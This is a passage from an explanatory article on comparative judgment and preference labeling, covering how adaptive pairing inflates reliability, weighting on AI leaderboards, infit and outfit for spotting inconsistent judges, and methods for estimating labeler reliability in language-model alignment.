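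Adaptive tests, which give each student harder or easier questions depending on earlier answers, avoid this problem. Test developers first try the questions on hundreds of students, so each question's difficulty is fixed before the test begins. In comparative judgment, judges compare each essay with other essays whose values are just as uncertain as its own.

Hamilton and Tawn prove that a given set of results leads to the same Bradley–Terry estimates whether the software chose the pairs randomly or adaptively, so you can't tell from the fitted scale alone that adaptive selection has stretched it. But adaptive selection produces results that stretch the scale more often. When the software matches two strong essays, one has to win, and the model then treats the winner as an essay that beats strong essays.

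### The same essays, paired two ways

In a 2019 study, Bramley and Vitello tested the problem on 150 real English essays, each a pupil's diary entry or blog. One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs, and a separate group judged random pairs. Benton and Gallacher later compared the results from the random pairs with ordinary marking.

To measure the stretching, examiners from the adaptive group also compared 20 of the essays in every possible pairing. Earlier results could not influence these pairings, so the spread of the resulting values served as a baseline for the adaptive scale.

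| | Examiners | Appearances per essay | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs, as reported | 18 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| Adaptive pairs, corrected for stretching | 18 | 14.4 | 0.84 |
| Random pairs | 16 | 13.3 | 0.72 |

The corrected figure is still higher than the one for random pairs, which suggests that the more closely matched pairs supplied extra information. But the two groups contained different people, and the adaptive group made slightly more comparisons, so the pairing may not explain the whole gap of 0.12.

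The extra reliability brought no visible gain in validity. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, an early summary with slightly different reliability figures, give the two outside measures as the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different essay. The scale from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with both. A slight difference among 150 essays could easily be chance, so this is not evidence that random pairing produces better scales. But the result makes it hard to believe that the adaptive scale was as superior as the reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.72 imply.

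SSR fell when Bramley and Vitello combined all the comparisons, even though each essay then had more than twice as many as in the adaptive study alone. This should have looked suspicious to anyone who relied on SSR. The additional comparisons had narrowed the inflated spread of the values, reducing their standard deviation from 4.65 logits to 1.52.

The harm from adaptivity depends on how people use the scale. Verhavert and colleagues point out that adaptivity may matter little to someone who needs only a rank order, but that it does matter if the values become exam scores, because it moves them away from the average. It also matters to a project that stops when SSR reaches a target such as 0.8 or 0.9, because an inflated SSR will reach the target early and the project will end with too few comparisons.

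### Making the pairing less adaptive

Kimbell accepts that the original software inflated SSR and describes how its developers responded. They had seen the problem in a study for the International Baccalaureate, an international exam organization, in which two groups of judges compared the same essays on the theory of knowledge. SSR was 0.95, but the two groups' scales correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics work that used the same software, SSR was around 0.9 and the correlations were nearly as high, at 0.86 and 0.87. The low correlation for the essays may partly reflect differences in what the judges valued, which SSR does not capture even when pairs are chosen at random.

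The developers simulated sets of 100 items and recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, rather than 0.67. They also advised ignoring SSR until each item had completed 15 rounds with the smaller gap, or 12 with the larger one. In a simulation with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits and a gap of 1.5, SSR was 0.87 after 12 rounds, 0.89 after 15 and above 0.9 after 20. Kimbell reports that Bramley considered that standard deviation realistic and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation.

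Bramley also asked whether adaptivity was still worth using. Kimbell replied that it is a matter of degree and that a moderate amount can save work safely. The saving must be modest. The information from a comparison, p(1 − p), is 0.15 for a pair 1.5 logits apart, while random pairs from a set with a standard deviation of 1.9 would average about 0.12. For a pair 2.5 logits apart it is 0.07, which is less than a typical random pair provides.

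De Vrindt and colleagues tried to improve the early rounds instead. Their method starts by pairing texts that are similar in wording and meaning, since these may also be similar in quality. Software can measure this similarity before anyone judges the texts, so the first pairs do not depend on a few lucky wins. The method then gradually gives more weight to the fitted values.

They tested this in simulations based on two sets of essays by 16-year-olds, with quality values taken from real projects. After 10 comparisons per essay, ordinary adaptive pairing overestimated reliability by 25% in one set and 52% in the other, so a true reliability of 0.60 would have appeared as 0.75 or 0.91. The error fell below 0.05, which they considered negligible, only after about 20 comparisons. Starting with similar texts reduced the error to that level sooner. Compared with random pairing, the error was smaller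 in the first set but lasted longer in the second, where the essays differed less in quality.

The true reliability was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than with random pairs. A school might reasonably decide that this gain isn't worth the trouble. The method worked best with one way of representing texts as numbers. A cruder one based on word counts did no better than random starting pairs for one of the two sets.

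### Comparing new items with a fixed set

Bramley instead suggested fixing the opponents' values in advance, as adaptive tests do with their questions. Judges first compare random pairs to build a reliable scale, and the analyst freezes its values. The software then pairs each new item only with items in this reference set. A lucky win can still raise the new item's value, but it can't change the opponent's.

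Verhavert and colleagues tested this with 160 economics essays from the International Baccalaureate. Fifteen examiners compared random pairs until each essay had appeared 30 times, which gave an SSR of 0.91. The researchers then removed 20 essays, whose values had a standard deviation of 2.15. Ten of the examiners placed these back on the scale by comparing them with the remaining 140, which served as the reference set. The researchers repeated this with less reliable versions of the reference set, built from only some of the original comparisons.

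| SSR of the reference set | Standard deviation of the 20 essays after 10 comparisons each |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.40 |
| 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 0.91 | 2.23 |

The stretching almost disappeared with the best reference set but remained with the weaker ones, partly because those sets had been fitted to few comparisons and were too spread out themselves. The examiners had seen the essays before and judged against the best set last, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how reliable a reference set has to be.

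In a simulation where the reference values were exactly right, 20 comparisons per new item gave an average reliability of 0.93, against 0.77 with random pairs, and the spread was correct. These savings don't count the judgments needed to build the reference set, about 2,400 in the real study. The method suits an exam board that sets a similar task every year. It could also suit a developer who repeatedly compares new versions of a chatbot with the same well-measured older ones, if the older models and the mix of prompts stay fixed.

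### Correcting the scale afterwards

Someone who already has adaptive data can try to correct the model's fit. Hamilton and Tawn reanalyzed the choices in Bramley and Vitello's data with several adjustments, including the common one that counts 20 wins out of 20 as 19.7.

| Adjustment | Standard deviation, adaptive pairs | Standard deviation, random pairs | Standard deviation, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
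| Common adjustment | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Fractional wins against every other item, weaker setting | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Fractional wins against every other item, stronger setting | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The common adjustment does little for adaptive data because it depends on an item's share of wins. An excellent essay that meets only excellent opponents wins about half its comparisons, so the adjustment barely changes its estimated value. The better alternative adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction for every pair of essays, which penalizes values that are far apart even when the judges never compared the two essays directly. For 150 essays, the weaker setting adds 0.002 of a win in each direction.

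On adaptive pairs, the stronger setting produced the spread closest to that of the combined data, but on random pairs it shrank the scale too much. The right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was and how much the items really differ, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

Hamilton and Tawn's preferred method avoids most of this guesswork by measuring the stretching directly. The analyst fits a scale, treats the fitted values as true, and simulates the whole project many times with the same pairing rule. If an essay has a fitted value of 3 and averages 4 in the simulations, the process seems to add 1, so the analyst subtracts 1 from the fitted value and reports 2. This is a form of bootstrapping, a technique for estimating error by repeatedly simulating or resampling data.

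In tests with 100 items and 20 rounds of Swiss-style pairing, 40 simulated repeats were enough to bring the average error in the values close to zero. This held for three distributions of quality and all four adjustments Hamilton and Tawn used for the initial fit. But the simulated judges followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real judges do not. The analyst also needs to know the exact pairing rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply the method to Bramley and Vitello's essays because details of the pairing software were unavailable.

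None of these corrections accounts for differences between judges. Splitting the judges in half after an adaptive project is also a poor check, because the two halves are not independent. It is better to have a second group judge the same work in a separate session and correlate the two scales, as Bramley recommended and the International Baccalaureate study did. No More Marking instead stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own.

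### Unequal sampling on leaderboards

A leaderboard's operators also have to decide which models to show each visitor. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons to show some models more often than others. The operators may want more votes on closely ranked models to settle their order, more votes on new models to score them quickly, and more appearances by highly ranked models to keep visitors satisfied.

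The rule that Chiang and colleagues described for Chatbot Arena in 2024 aims at precision. It picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. In simplified form, if a pair has n votes and their variance is v, the uncertainty is √(v/n), and another vote reduces it by

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

If two pairs are equally close but one has 100 votes and the other has 1,000, the rule would choose the first about 32 times as often. Closeness matters less. Between two pairs with the same number of votes, the rule would choose an even match only about 2.3 times as often as one that splits 95 to 5. So it mainly fills gaps in the data, and it does not repeatedly pair winners with winners as Pollitt's software did.

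Other sources of imbalance are unrelated to precision. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, criticized Arena for showing proprietary models more often than open-weight models, which anyone can download. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They were concerned partly about fairness, because a company that receives more prompts and votes can use them to tune its models for the leaderboard.

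Extra votes do not in themselves raise an AI model's score. If the Bradley–Terry model describes voters correctly, ten times as many votes only shrink the score's standard error to about a third of its size. But voters' preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so the choice of pairs can change the ranking.

Suppose voters' preferences are circular, so that model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the site shows every pair equally often, the three models tie. If it shows A against B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the fit puts A 0.35 logits ahead of B, or about 60 Arena points, with C halfway between them. The gap appears even though voters' preferences are the same, because the fit gives most weight to the pair shown most often.

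### Inflated reliability and intervals that miss

Adaptive sampling can inflate SSR and can also make confidence intervals misleading, but these are different problems. SSR describes a whole scale, and it is too high when chance has stretched that scale. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for one score or for the gap between two scores. If someone repeated the whole data collection many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value, and the interval method fails if fewer do.

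On a small set of essays, the two usually occur together, because the standard errors are too small for how far the stretched values are from the truth. On a large leaderboard, the intervals can be badly wrong even though adaptive sampling barely changes SSR. Each model has thousands of votes, so lucky early wins hardly matter, and SSR would be close to 1 either way. In the example of the three models, 12,000 votes would put the gap between A and B at about 60 points, give or take 7. Under equal sampling the gap would be zero, which is far outside that interval. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 60.

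Sargent and colleagues correct for this by giving each vote a weight equal to 1 divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair at that moment. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit adjusts the scores until each model's predicted wins match its actual wins. The corrected fit adjusts them until, for each model,

sum of (1/π) × (y − p) = 0

Here π is the probability of choosing the pair, y is 1 if the model won and 0 if it lost, and p is the predicted probability of a win. In the example, A meets B with probability 10/12 and each of the other pairs appears with probability 1/12, so the weights are 1.2 and 12. Each rare pair now has the same total weight as the common one, and the three models tie again. Chiang and colleagues used the same kind of weighting in 2024.

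The weights estimate what the scores would be if every pair of models counted equally. A company deciding between two models might care more about the votes on those two. But equal weighting keeps the meaning of a score from changing whenever the site changes its sampling rule, as it would without weights.

Earlier votes also influence which pairs appear later, so the votes are not the independent draws that standard interval formulas assume. Sargent and colleagues prove that their intervals reach the stated coverage as votes accumulate, even when the sampling depends on earlier results and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. This guarantee applies to large samples, so it offers little assurance to a school with 12 comparisons per essay. Their correction also would not have worked for Pollitt's software, because it requires every pair to have some chance of appearing, and software that always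 picks the best available match gives most pairs no chance.

Weighting can also make the scores noisy, because the few votes on a pair that was very unlikely to appear receive very large weights. Sargent and colleagues reduce this noise with an AI judge that predicts how people would vote on many prompts that nobody has rated. They then use the real votes to estimate and remove the judge's bias. If the judge's predictions are uninformative, the method gives them almost no weight. In simulations, this cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. But they also prove that a site with an imperfect AI judge must always sample some pairs at random.

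Adaptive sampling doesn't guarantee a precise ranking either. In October 2026, according to Sargent and colleagues, the model at the top of Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have held any rank from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 plausible ranks each. To make such intervals trustworthy, a site has to record the probability of choosing each pair at the time it makes the choice. Analysts who have only the votes can estimate those probabilities from how often each pair appeared, but the estimates will be rough if the sampling rule changed during data collection.

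## Finding judges who do not fit the rest

An analyst can use a fitted scale to check the judges. The fitted values give the probability of every choice, so the analyst can identify a judge who often picks the weaker item. Researchers call this pattern misfit and usually measure it with two statistics, infit and outfit, which, like SSR, come from the Rasch model.

### Residuals, infit and outfit

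In each comparison, the favorite is the item with the higher fitted value, and p is its predicted chance of winning. Let x be 1 if the judge picked the favorite and 0 if not. The residual of the choice is x − p, which analysts square to remove minus signs. According to No More Marking's *Judge Infit*, a squared residual near 0 means the choice was in line with the others, and one near 1 means it went against them.

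If a judge chooses as the model predicts, the squared residuals for a given p will average p(1 − p) in the long run. Infit and outfit compare the actual squared residuals with this expected value:

infit = sum of (x − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

outfit = average of [(x − p)² / p(1 − p)]

Both should be close to 1. A higher value means more surprises than the model predicts, and a lower value means fewer.

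Suppose a judge compares four pairs whose favorites should win with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

| Favorite's chance | p(1 − p) | Squared residual if the judge picks the favorite | Squared residual if the judge picks the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a judge picks every favorite, the squared residuals sum to 0.46. The expected sum is 0.74, so infit is 0.62. Outfit is 0.51. If the judge picks against the favorite only in the pair where the favorite has a 0.9 probability of being chosen, infit rises to 1.70 and outfit to 2.73. Doing so only in the 0.6 pair raises them less, to 0.89 and 0.72, because that choice has a probability of 0.4 under the model.

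Outfit is more sensitive to the 0.9 pair because it divides each squared residual by its own expected value before averaging. For the reversed 0.9 pair, the result is 0.81 / 0.09 = 9, which is also the odds against the choice. Infit sums the squared residuals and their expected values before dividing, and no squared residual can exceed 1, so a single choice has limited influence.

A single misclick can raise outfit much more than infit. Suppose a judge making 20 choices clicks the wrong button on a pair 4 logits apart. The odds against that choice were about 55 to 1, so it alone adds 55 / 20, or about 2.7, to outfit. It adds only about 0.3 to infit if p(1 − p) averages 0.15, as it did for random pairs of the Belgian texts. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) gives a similar example from testing, in which someone who misses the easiest of 16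 questions but otherwise answers as expected has an outfit of 3.8 and an infit of 1.0.

Outfit is useful for finding isolated slips, while infit is the better summary of a judge. Johansson (2025, *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models*) found in simulations of test questions that outfit was worse than infit at identifying faulty questions, and doubted that outfit was useful for this at all.

### Close pairs hide careless judges

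How much a careless judge stands out depends on the pairs. If the two outputs are the same distance apart in every pair and the fitted values are right, infit and outfit are equal, and we can calculate their expected value for three kinds of judge.

| Gap in every pair (logits) | Always picks the favorite | Tosses a coin | Always picks the other item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
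| 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.23 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 2.35 | 4.48 |

A judge cannot misfit on perfectly even pairs, because the model gives both outcomes the same probability. At 0.67 logits, the gap that Pollitt's adaptive software aimed for, a judge who never reads the essays would have an infit of only about 1.23. On random pairs of the Belgian texts, the same judge's infit would be about 2.3. Closely matched pairs therefore provide the most information about the items but the least about the judges. A developer whose labelers mostly compare similar answers has the same problem, and could add some pairs with a clear favorite to check the labelers.

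In *Simulation-based checks of Rasch diagnostics*, McGrane simulated eight judges who each made 78 or 79 comparisons of seven items. Two judges chose at random and had infit values of 1.42 and 1.34. The other six had values from 0.85 to 0.96.

### Where to draw the line

The most common rule flags judges whose infit is more than two standard deviations above the average. RM Compare's *Judge Misfit*, a guide to a commercial judging platform, describes this rule, and No More Marking uses a similar one to exclude judges from moderation in its national assessments. Other analysts use fixed limits. Linacre's *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?* describes values from 0.5 to 1.5 as productive for measurement. For judged work where raters are supposed to agree, Wright and Linacre suggest 0.4 to 1.2, but add that there are no hard-and-fast rules.

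These limits lead to opposite verdicts on McGrane's two random judges.

| Rule | Upper limit for infit | Random judges flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 1.48 | Neither |
| Linacre | 1.5 | Neither |
| No More Marking, primary schools | 1.74 | Neither |
| No More Marking, secondary schools | 1.29 | Both |
| Wright and Linacre, judged work | 1.2 | Both |

The two-standard-deviation rule fails here because the random judges raise both the average and the standard deviation, which makes each of them harder to detect. In a group of five or fewer, the rule can never flag anyone, because no value in a group that small can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a large group, it will nearly always flag somebody, even if all the judges are careful.

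The fixed limits have a weak basis too. According to *How Much is Enough?*, another common range, 0.8 to 1.2, comes from well-behaved multiple-choice tests. Johansson points out that neither of the two sources researchers usually cite for their limits seems to rely on simulations.

No More Marking instead publishes values from its own assessments. The last column gives the infit at which a judge seems inconsistent with the others.

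| Assessment | Choices by the judge | Average infit | Suggests inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (short texts, many judges) | 0–20 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| Primary | 21 or more | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Secondary (longer texts, fewer judges) | 0–20 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Secondary | 21 or more | 0.91 | 1.29 |

An infit of 1.5 would be suspicious for a secondary teacher but not for a primary teacher. This may be partly because each judge in a small group has more influence on the scale, and therefore on the predictions the analyst compares them with.

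The limits are looser for judges with few choices because one odd decision can dominate the total. No More Marking treats infit as a reliable guide only after at least 20 decisions. McGrane cites a rough approximation from research on test questions, in which the variance of infit over N choices is about 2/N for a judge who fits the model perfectly. Two standard deviations above 1 is 1.63 for 20 choices, 1.32 for 80 and 1.09 for 1,000. A labeler with 1,000 choices and an infit of 1.15 almost certainly differs from the others, but the difference may be too small to matter.

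The best way to set a cut-off for infit is to simulate the project. The analyst uses the fitted values to generate choices from imaginary judges who follow the model on the same pairs, then refits the scale, which is an important step, and calculates each judge's infit. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high infit gets by chance. In McGrane's simulations of test questions, a standard significance test based on infit wrongly flagged 11.5% of good questions with 250 test takers and 68.4% with 4,000. Simulated cut-offs kept the false alarm rate at about 5% or less.

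Even a well-calibrated cut-off misses many careless judges, so a project whose judges all pass may still include several who weren't paying attention. In another of McGrane's designs, four of the 20 judges were erratic and there were only six items. Simulated cut-offs caught 21.5% of the erratic judges, and only 5.3% after a correction for testing all 20 judges at once.

### What low values mean

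A low infit means that a judge picked the favorite more often than the model predicts. This is usually harmless. Linacre and Wright write that low values reduce precision without changing the meaning of a measure. However, Linacre warns that values below 0.5 can come with misleadingly high reliability.

Low infit values may be a side effect of other judges' high ones. McGrane's six careful judges had an average infit of 0.88, probably because the two random judges narrowed the spread of the fitted values, so the model predicted more upsets than the careful judges produced. Johansson found the same effect with test questions and recommends removing the worst case, refitting the model, and checking again before removing another.

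Low values can also mean that the judges did not work independently. *Diagnosing Misfit* (Wright, 1991) lists "apparent unanimity" and possible collusion for a judge whose infit and outfit are both low. If labelers secretly asked the same chatbot for its verdicts, their choices would agree closely and both values would be low. The software would still count each copied verdict as independent evidence.

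When AI does most of the judging, No More Marking advises against using infit and recommends checking how often people agree with the AI instead. If 90% of the choices come from AI, the share the company suggests to schools, a teacher's infit mainly measures how far the teacher's choices differ from the AI's.

### What misfit cannot show

Infit and outfit measure distance from the consensus, so they cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. In the Sydney example, 95 of 100 labelers chose the confident wrong answer, so the scale gives that answer a 95% chance of winning. This pair contributes 0.9025 / 0.0475, or 19, to the outfit of each of the five labelers who correctly chose Canberra, and about 0.05 to the outfit of each of the others. A labeler who checked the facts on many such pairs could have the worst outfit in the project.

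A high infit value also doesn't show why a judge differs from the rest. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* repeats an early list of possible causes of odd test answers, including guessing, cheating, sleeping and cultural bias. A labeler who tosses a coin and one who carefully applies a standard unrelated to everyone else's will have the same infit on average, because each picks the others' favorite half the time, however strongly the others prefer it.

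A flag is therefore a reason to look at the judge's work. No More Marking suggests checking the median time per decision, since a judge may have rushed, and then reviewing the surprising decisions. It also calculates infit for each script, and a value above about 2 suggests that judges disagreed about the script. If a judge's surprising decisions all involve a few such scripts, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

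Some data also let researchers check a judge without relying on the consensus, by counting how often the judge's choices among three items are circular. Random choices are circular a quarter of the time. In McGrane's simulation, the two random judges were circular in 37% and 30% of the triples they had completed. None of the four careful judges whose figures McGrane lists exceeded 8%. A judge who dissents consistently would have few circular triples but a high infit. The check works only if one person compares all three pairs in a triple, which rarely happens when software draws pairs at random from 100 essays. A developer could make the check possible by asking a labeler to compare three answers to the same prompt two at a time.

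Removing judges who do not fit the rest raises agreement even if those judges were right, as does dropping disputed pairs. An analyst who excludes judges should therefore report the results both with and without them.

### What a developer needs to record

A training set with one label per pair has no fitted value for each response, so the predictions used to calculate infit must come from another source. One solution is to have several labelers judge some of the same pairs. For example, *btm_fit_statistics.R*, a script for fitting Bradley–Terry models, also compares each judge with the majority, but only on pairs with at least three judgments.

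Comparing a judge with the majority inflates a careless judge's agreement rate if the majority includes that judge's own vote. Suppose three judges label each pair, and two of them agree with each other on 73% of pairs. A third judge who tosses a coin matches them on half of the pairs where they agree. On the remaining 27%, the other two split, so the coin toss decides the majority. The third judge therefore matches the majority on 63.5% of all pairs. Excluding the judge's own vote and skipping pairs where the other two split lowers the agreement rate to 50%.

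The other solution is to calculate infit as usual, but from a reward model's predictions. The analyst should exclude the choices of the labeler under review from the reward model's training data, because the model may otherwise have learned them.

But a labeler can then look unreliable because the reward model is wrong. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) found in *Towards Reliable Alignment* that reward models often disagree with one another, which they attribute to small datasets and randomness in training. Overconfident reward models can also make labelers look unreliable. If a reward model gives the responses it favors a 98% chance of winning when labelers prefer them 90% of the time, an ordinary labeler will have an infit of nearly 5. Averaging predictions over several reward models and comparing labelers who judged similar pairs reduces both problems, but does not help if all the reward models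 have learned the same bias toward long answers.

### Attention checks and repeated pairs

An attention check is a pair with a known right answer, such as a sensible reply and a reply to a different question. The developer mixes these checks in with the ordinary pairs. Because the developer sets the answer, a labeler's result does not depend on what other labelers think.

Passing one check is weak evidence that a labeler is careful, since someone who guesses at random passes it half the time. With ten checks and one failure allowed, a random guesser passes overall about 1% of the time, while a labeler who gets each check right 98% of the time still passes overall 98% of the time.

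Easy checks catch only labelers who aren't reading, so all 95 who preferred Sydney might have passed them. A harder check could test whether labelers verify what they read by pairing a long, confident answer that contains a factual error with a short, correct one. The developer has to know which answer is correct, so these checks work better for facts and code than for poems.

Repeated pairs show whether a labeler's choices are stable. Someone who tosses a coin will repeat a choice half the time, while a careful dissenter should do so more often. A high infit with good repeatability therefore points to a different standard rather than carelessness. The software should swap the order of the answers the second time, or a labeler who always clicks on the left will seem perfectly consistent. Even with the swap, a labeler who always picks the longer answer will seem consistent.

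People who try hard also change their minds, and participants in the small memory study repeated only 68% of their choices. With 20 repeated pairs, chance alone moves a labeler's result by about 10 percentage points, which is too much to distinguish 68% from 50% with confidence. With 100 pairs, chance moves the result by about 5 points.

### Estimating reliability during training

Instead of removing labelers, a developer can give more weight to the ones who seem more reliable. The main difficulty is that scoring the labelers requires the right answers, and finding those requires knowing which labelers to trust. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed alternating between the two tasks. The software estimates the answers, uses them to score the labelers, uses the scores to improve the answers, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

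Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to preference labels and call it reliability-guided preference optimization. They assume each pair has a true but unknown verdict: A is better, B is better, or they tie. For each possible true verdict, the method estimates how often each labeler gives each of the three answers.

The method can overturn a majority. Suppose there are no ties, one labeler is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first picks A and the others pick B. If A is better, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the labeling, A now has an 80% chance of being better. The method then credits the first labeler with 0.8 of a correct answer for this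 pair and each of the others with 0.2, and uses these credits to update their scores.

The next step weights each pair for training by how evenly the labelers split, with more reliable labelers counting for more. When four equally reliable labelers judge a pair, the weight is 0.88 if all four agree, 0.59 if they split three to one, and 0.50 if they split evenly. Contested pairs therefore get more than half the weight of unanimous ones. The method excludes pairs it classifies as ties.

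Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with about four labels each, supplied by 227 people. The average reliability score was 0.646. Some people scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few pairs for a stable estimate, a weakness infit shares. The score also depends on how people use ties, because it averages a labeler's accuracy over the three possible verdicts. Someone who always spots the better answer but never marks a tie gets only 0.67.

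Ties rose from 12% of pairs, when every vote had equal weight, to 29%, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177.

The researchers then used the results in three training methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested each method with two datasets and two small language models, and measured three win rates for each combination on benchmarks judged by an AI. Reliability estimation raised 32 of the 36 win rates, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and lowered the other four.

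| Training on MultiPref (Llama 3 8B) | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without labels marked as unsure | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weights for agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimation only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Weighting pairs by agreement helped little until the method also estimated reliability. On Arena-Hard, dropping the 4% of labels that people had marked as unsure or random guesses was enough alone to get about half the gain. Any developer can do this by asking labelers how confident they are.

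The gains may not come from knowing whom to trust. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its labelers, so Huang and colleagues treated all the labels in the first position as one person's, all those in the second as another's, and so on up to six. Training still improved. They argue that scores differ systematically between positions, but much of the benefit may come from discarding disputed pairs. A developer could test this by dropping the same number of pairs, choosing those with the closest votes.

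The method also needs several labels per pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, avoid this by using the language model in training as a second opinion. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the labeler's choice, and r the labeler's estimated reliability. Then

chance that the label is correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Suppose r is 0.9. If the model considers either output equally likely to be better, p is 0.5 and the label has a 90% chance of being correct. If the model gives the labeler's choice only a 5% probability, that chance falls to 32%, and the label moves the model toward that choice less than a third as strongly as in ordinary DPO. A labeler's new reliability is the average of these chances over all their labels.

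On MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the same Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%. Cao and colleagues also reversed some labels at random in copies of another dataset, and the estimated reliability closely followed the true figure. But random errors are the easiest kind to detect this way, because they don't resemble anything the model has learned to prefer. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues study the case in which the risk of a reversed label varies from pair to pair.

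Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates reach each labeler's true reliability if the model's predictions are already correct. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. If the model already prefers answers that confidently name Sydney as Australia's capital, a labeler who keeps choosing Canberra will lose influence with every correct label. Attention checks built from such pairs would show the developer that the labelers with the lowest reliability scores were answering correctly.

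## Telling error from real disagreement

Labelers can disagree for reasons that infit doesn't reveal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the MultiPref dataset in which labelers disagreed about length. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

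Two labelers could disagree about which answer is better for four reasons. One may have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button. They may have read the question differently, with one choosing the more informative answer and the other choosing the one they would rather receive. They may have read it the same way but value different things, such as thoroughness and brevity. Or neither may care which answer is chosen, and each picked one because the task required it.

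### Four tests

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. Developers can check this only by collecting more than one label.

| Source of disagreement | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Repeat the pair later, in the other order | The labeler changes this choice but repeats most others |
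| Different readings | Reword or narrow the question | Labelers agree once the question is specific |
| Different values | Compare groups of labelers | The groups still differ when the question is specific |
| No preference | Offer a "no preference" option | Many labelers take it |

Asking people to judge the same pair more than once can show that a divided vote comes from people with settled views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people saw the same six pairs twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the layout changed each time.

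| Type of pair | How all the choices split | How often people made their own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | At least 99% for one patient | 99.0–99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63% to 37% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 53% to 47% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 72% to 28% | 87.9% |

Judgments of the second controversial pair split almost evenly. Most of the disagreement was between people, although individuals also wavered. These people made their usual choice 86% of the time, compared with an average of about 59% if each had chosen by tossing a coin 20 times.

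Showing a labeler the same pair twice is less useful for telling a slip from a missing preference, since either can change the answer. Including some pairs with an obvious winner helps. A labeler who also changes their answers on those pairs is probably careless, while one who changes them only on close pairs may have no firm preference there.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 5% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. With 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

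A developer can test whether labelers interpret a question differently by rewording it. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" should get the same answers. The new wording must not add a criterion, such as completeness, because labelers would then have a good reason to answer differently. A developer can also narrow the question. In the *Safe RLHF* project, agreement rose when crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately.

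Narrowing a question can raise agreement but damage validity. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who defined television violence so precisely that their coders agreed closely. But the coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing disagreement about observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, and keeping it where people must draw on their own beliefs.

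Comparing groups works best when the developer has some idea of who might differ. Suppose 100 nurses and 100 patients compare two answers about a drug, and 70 of the nurses but only 50 of the patients prefer A. Overall, 60% prefer A, but the 20-point gap between the groups is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The nurses and patients may still have interpreted "better" differently, so the developer should repeat the comparison with a narrower question before concluding that their values differ.

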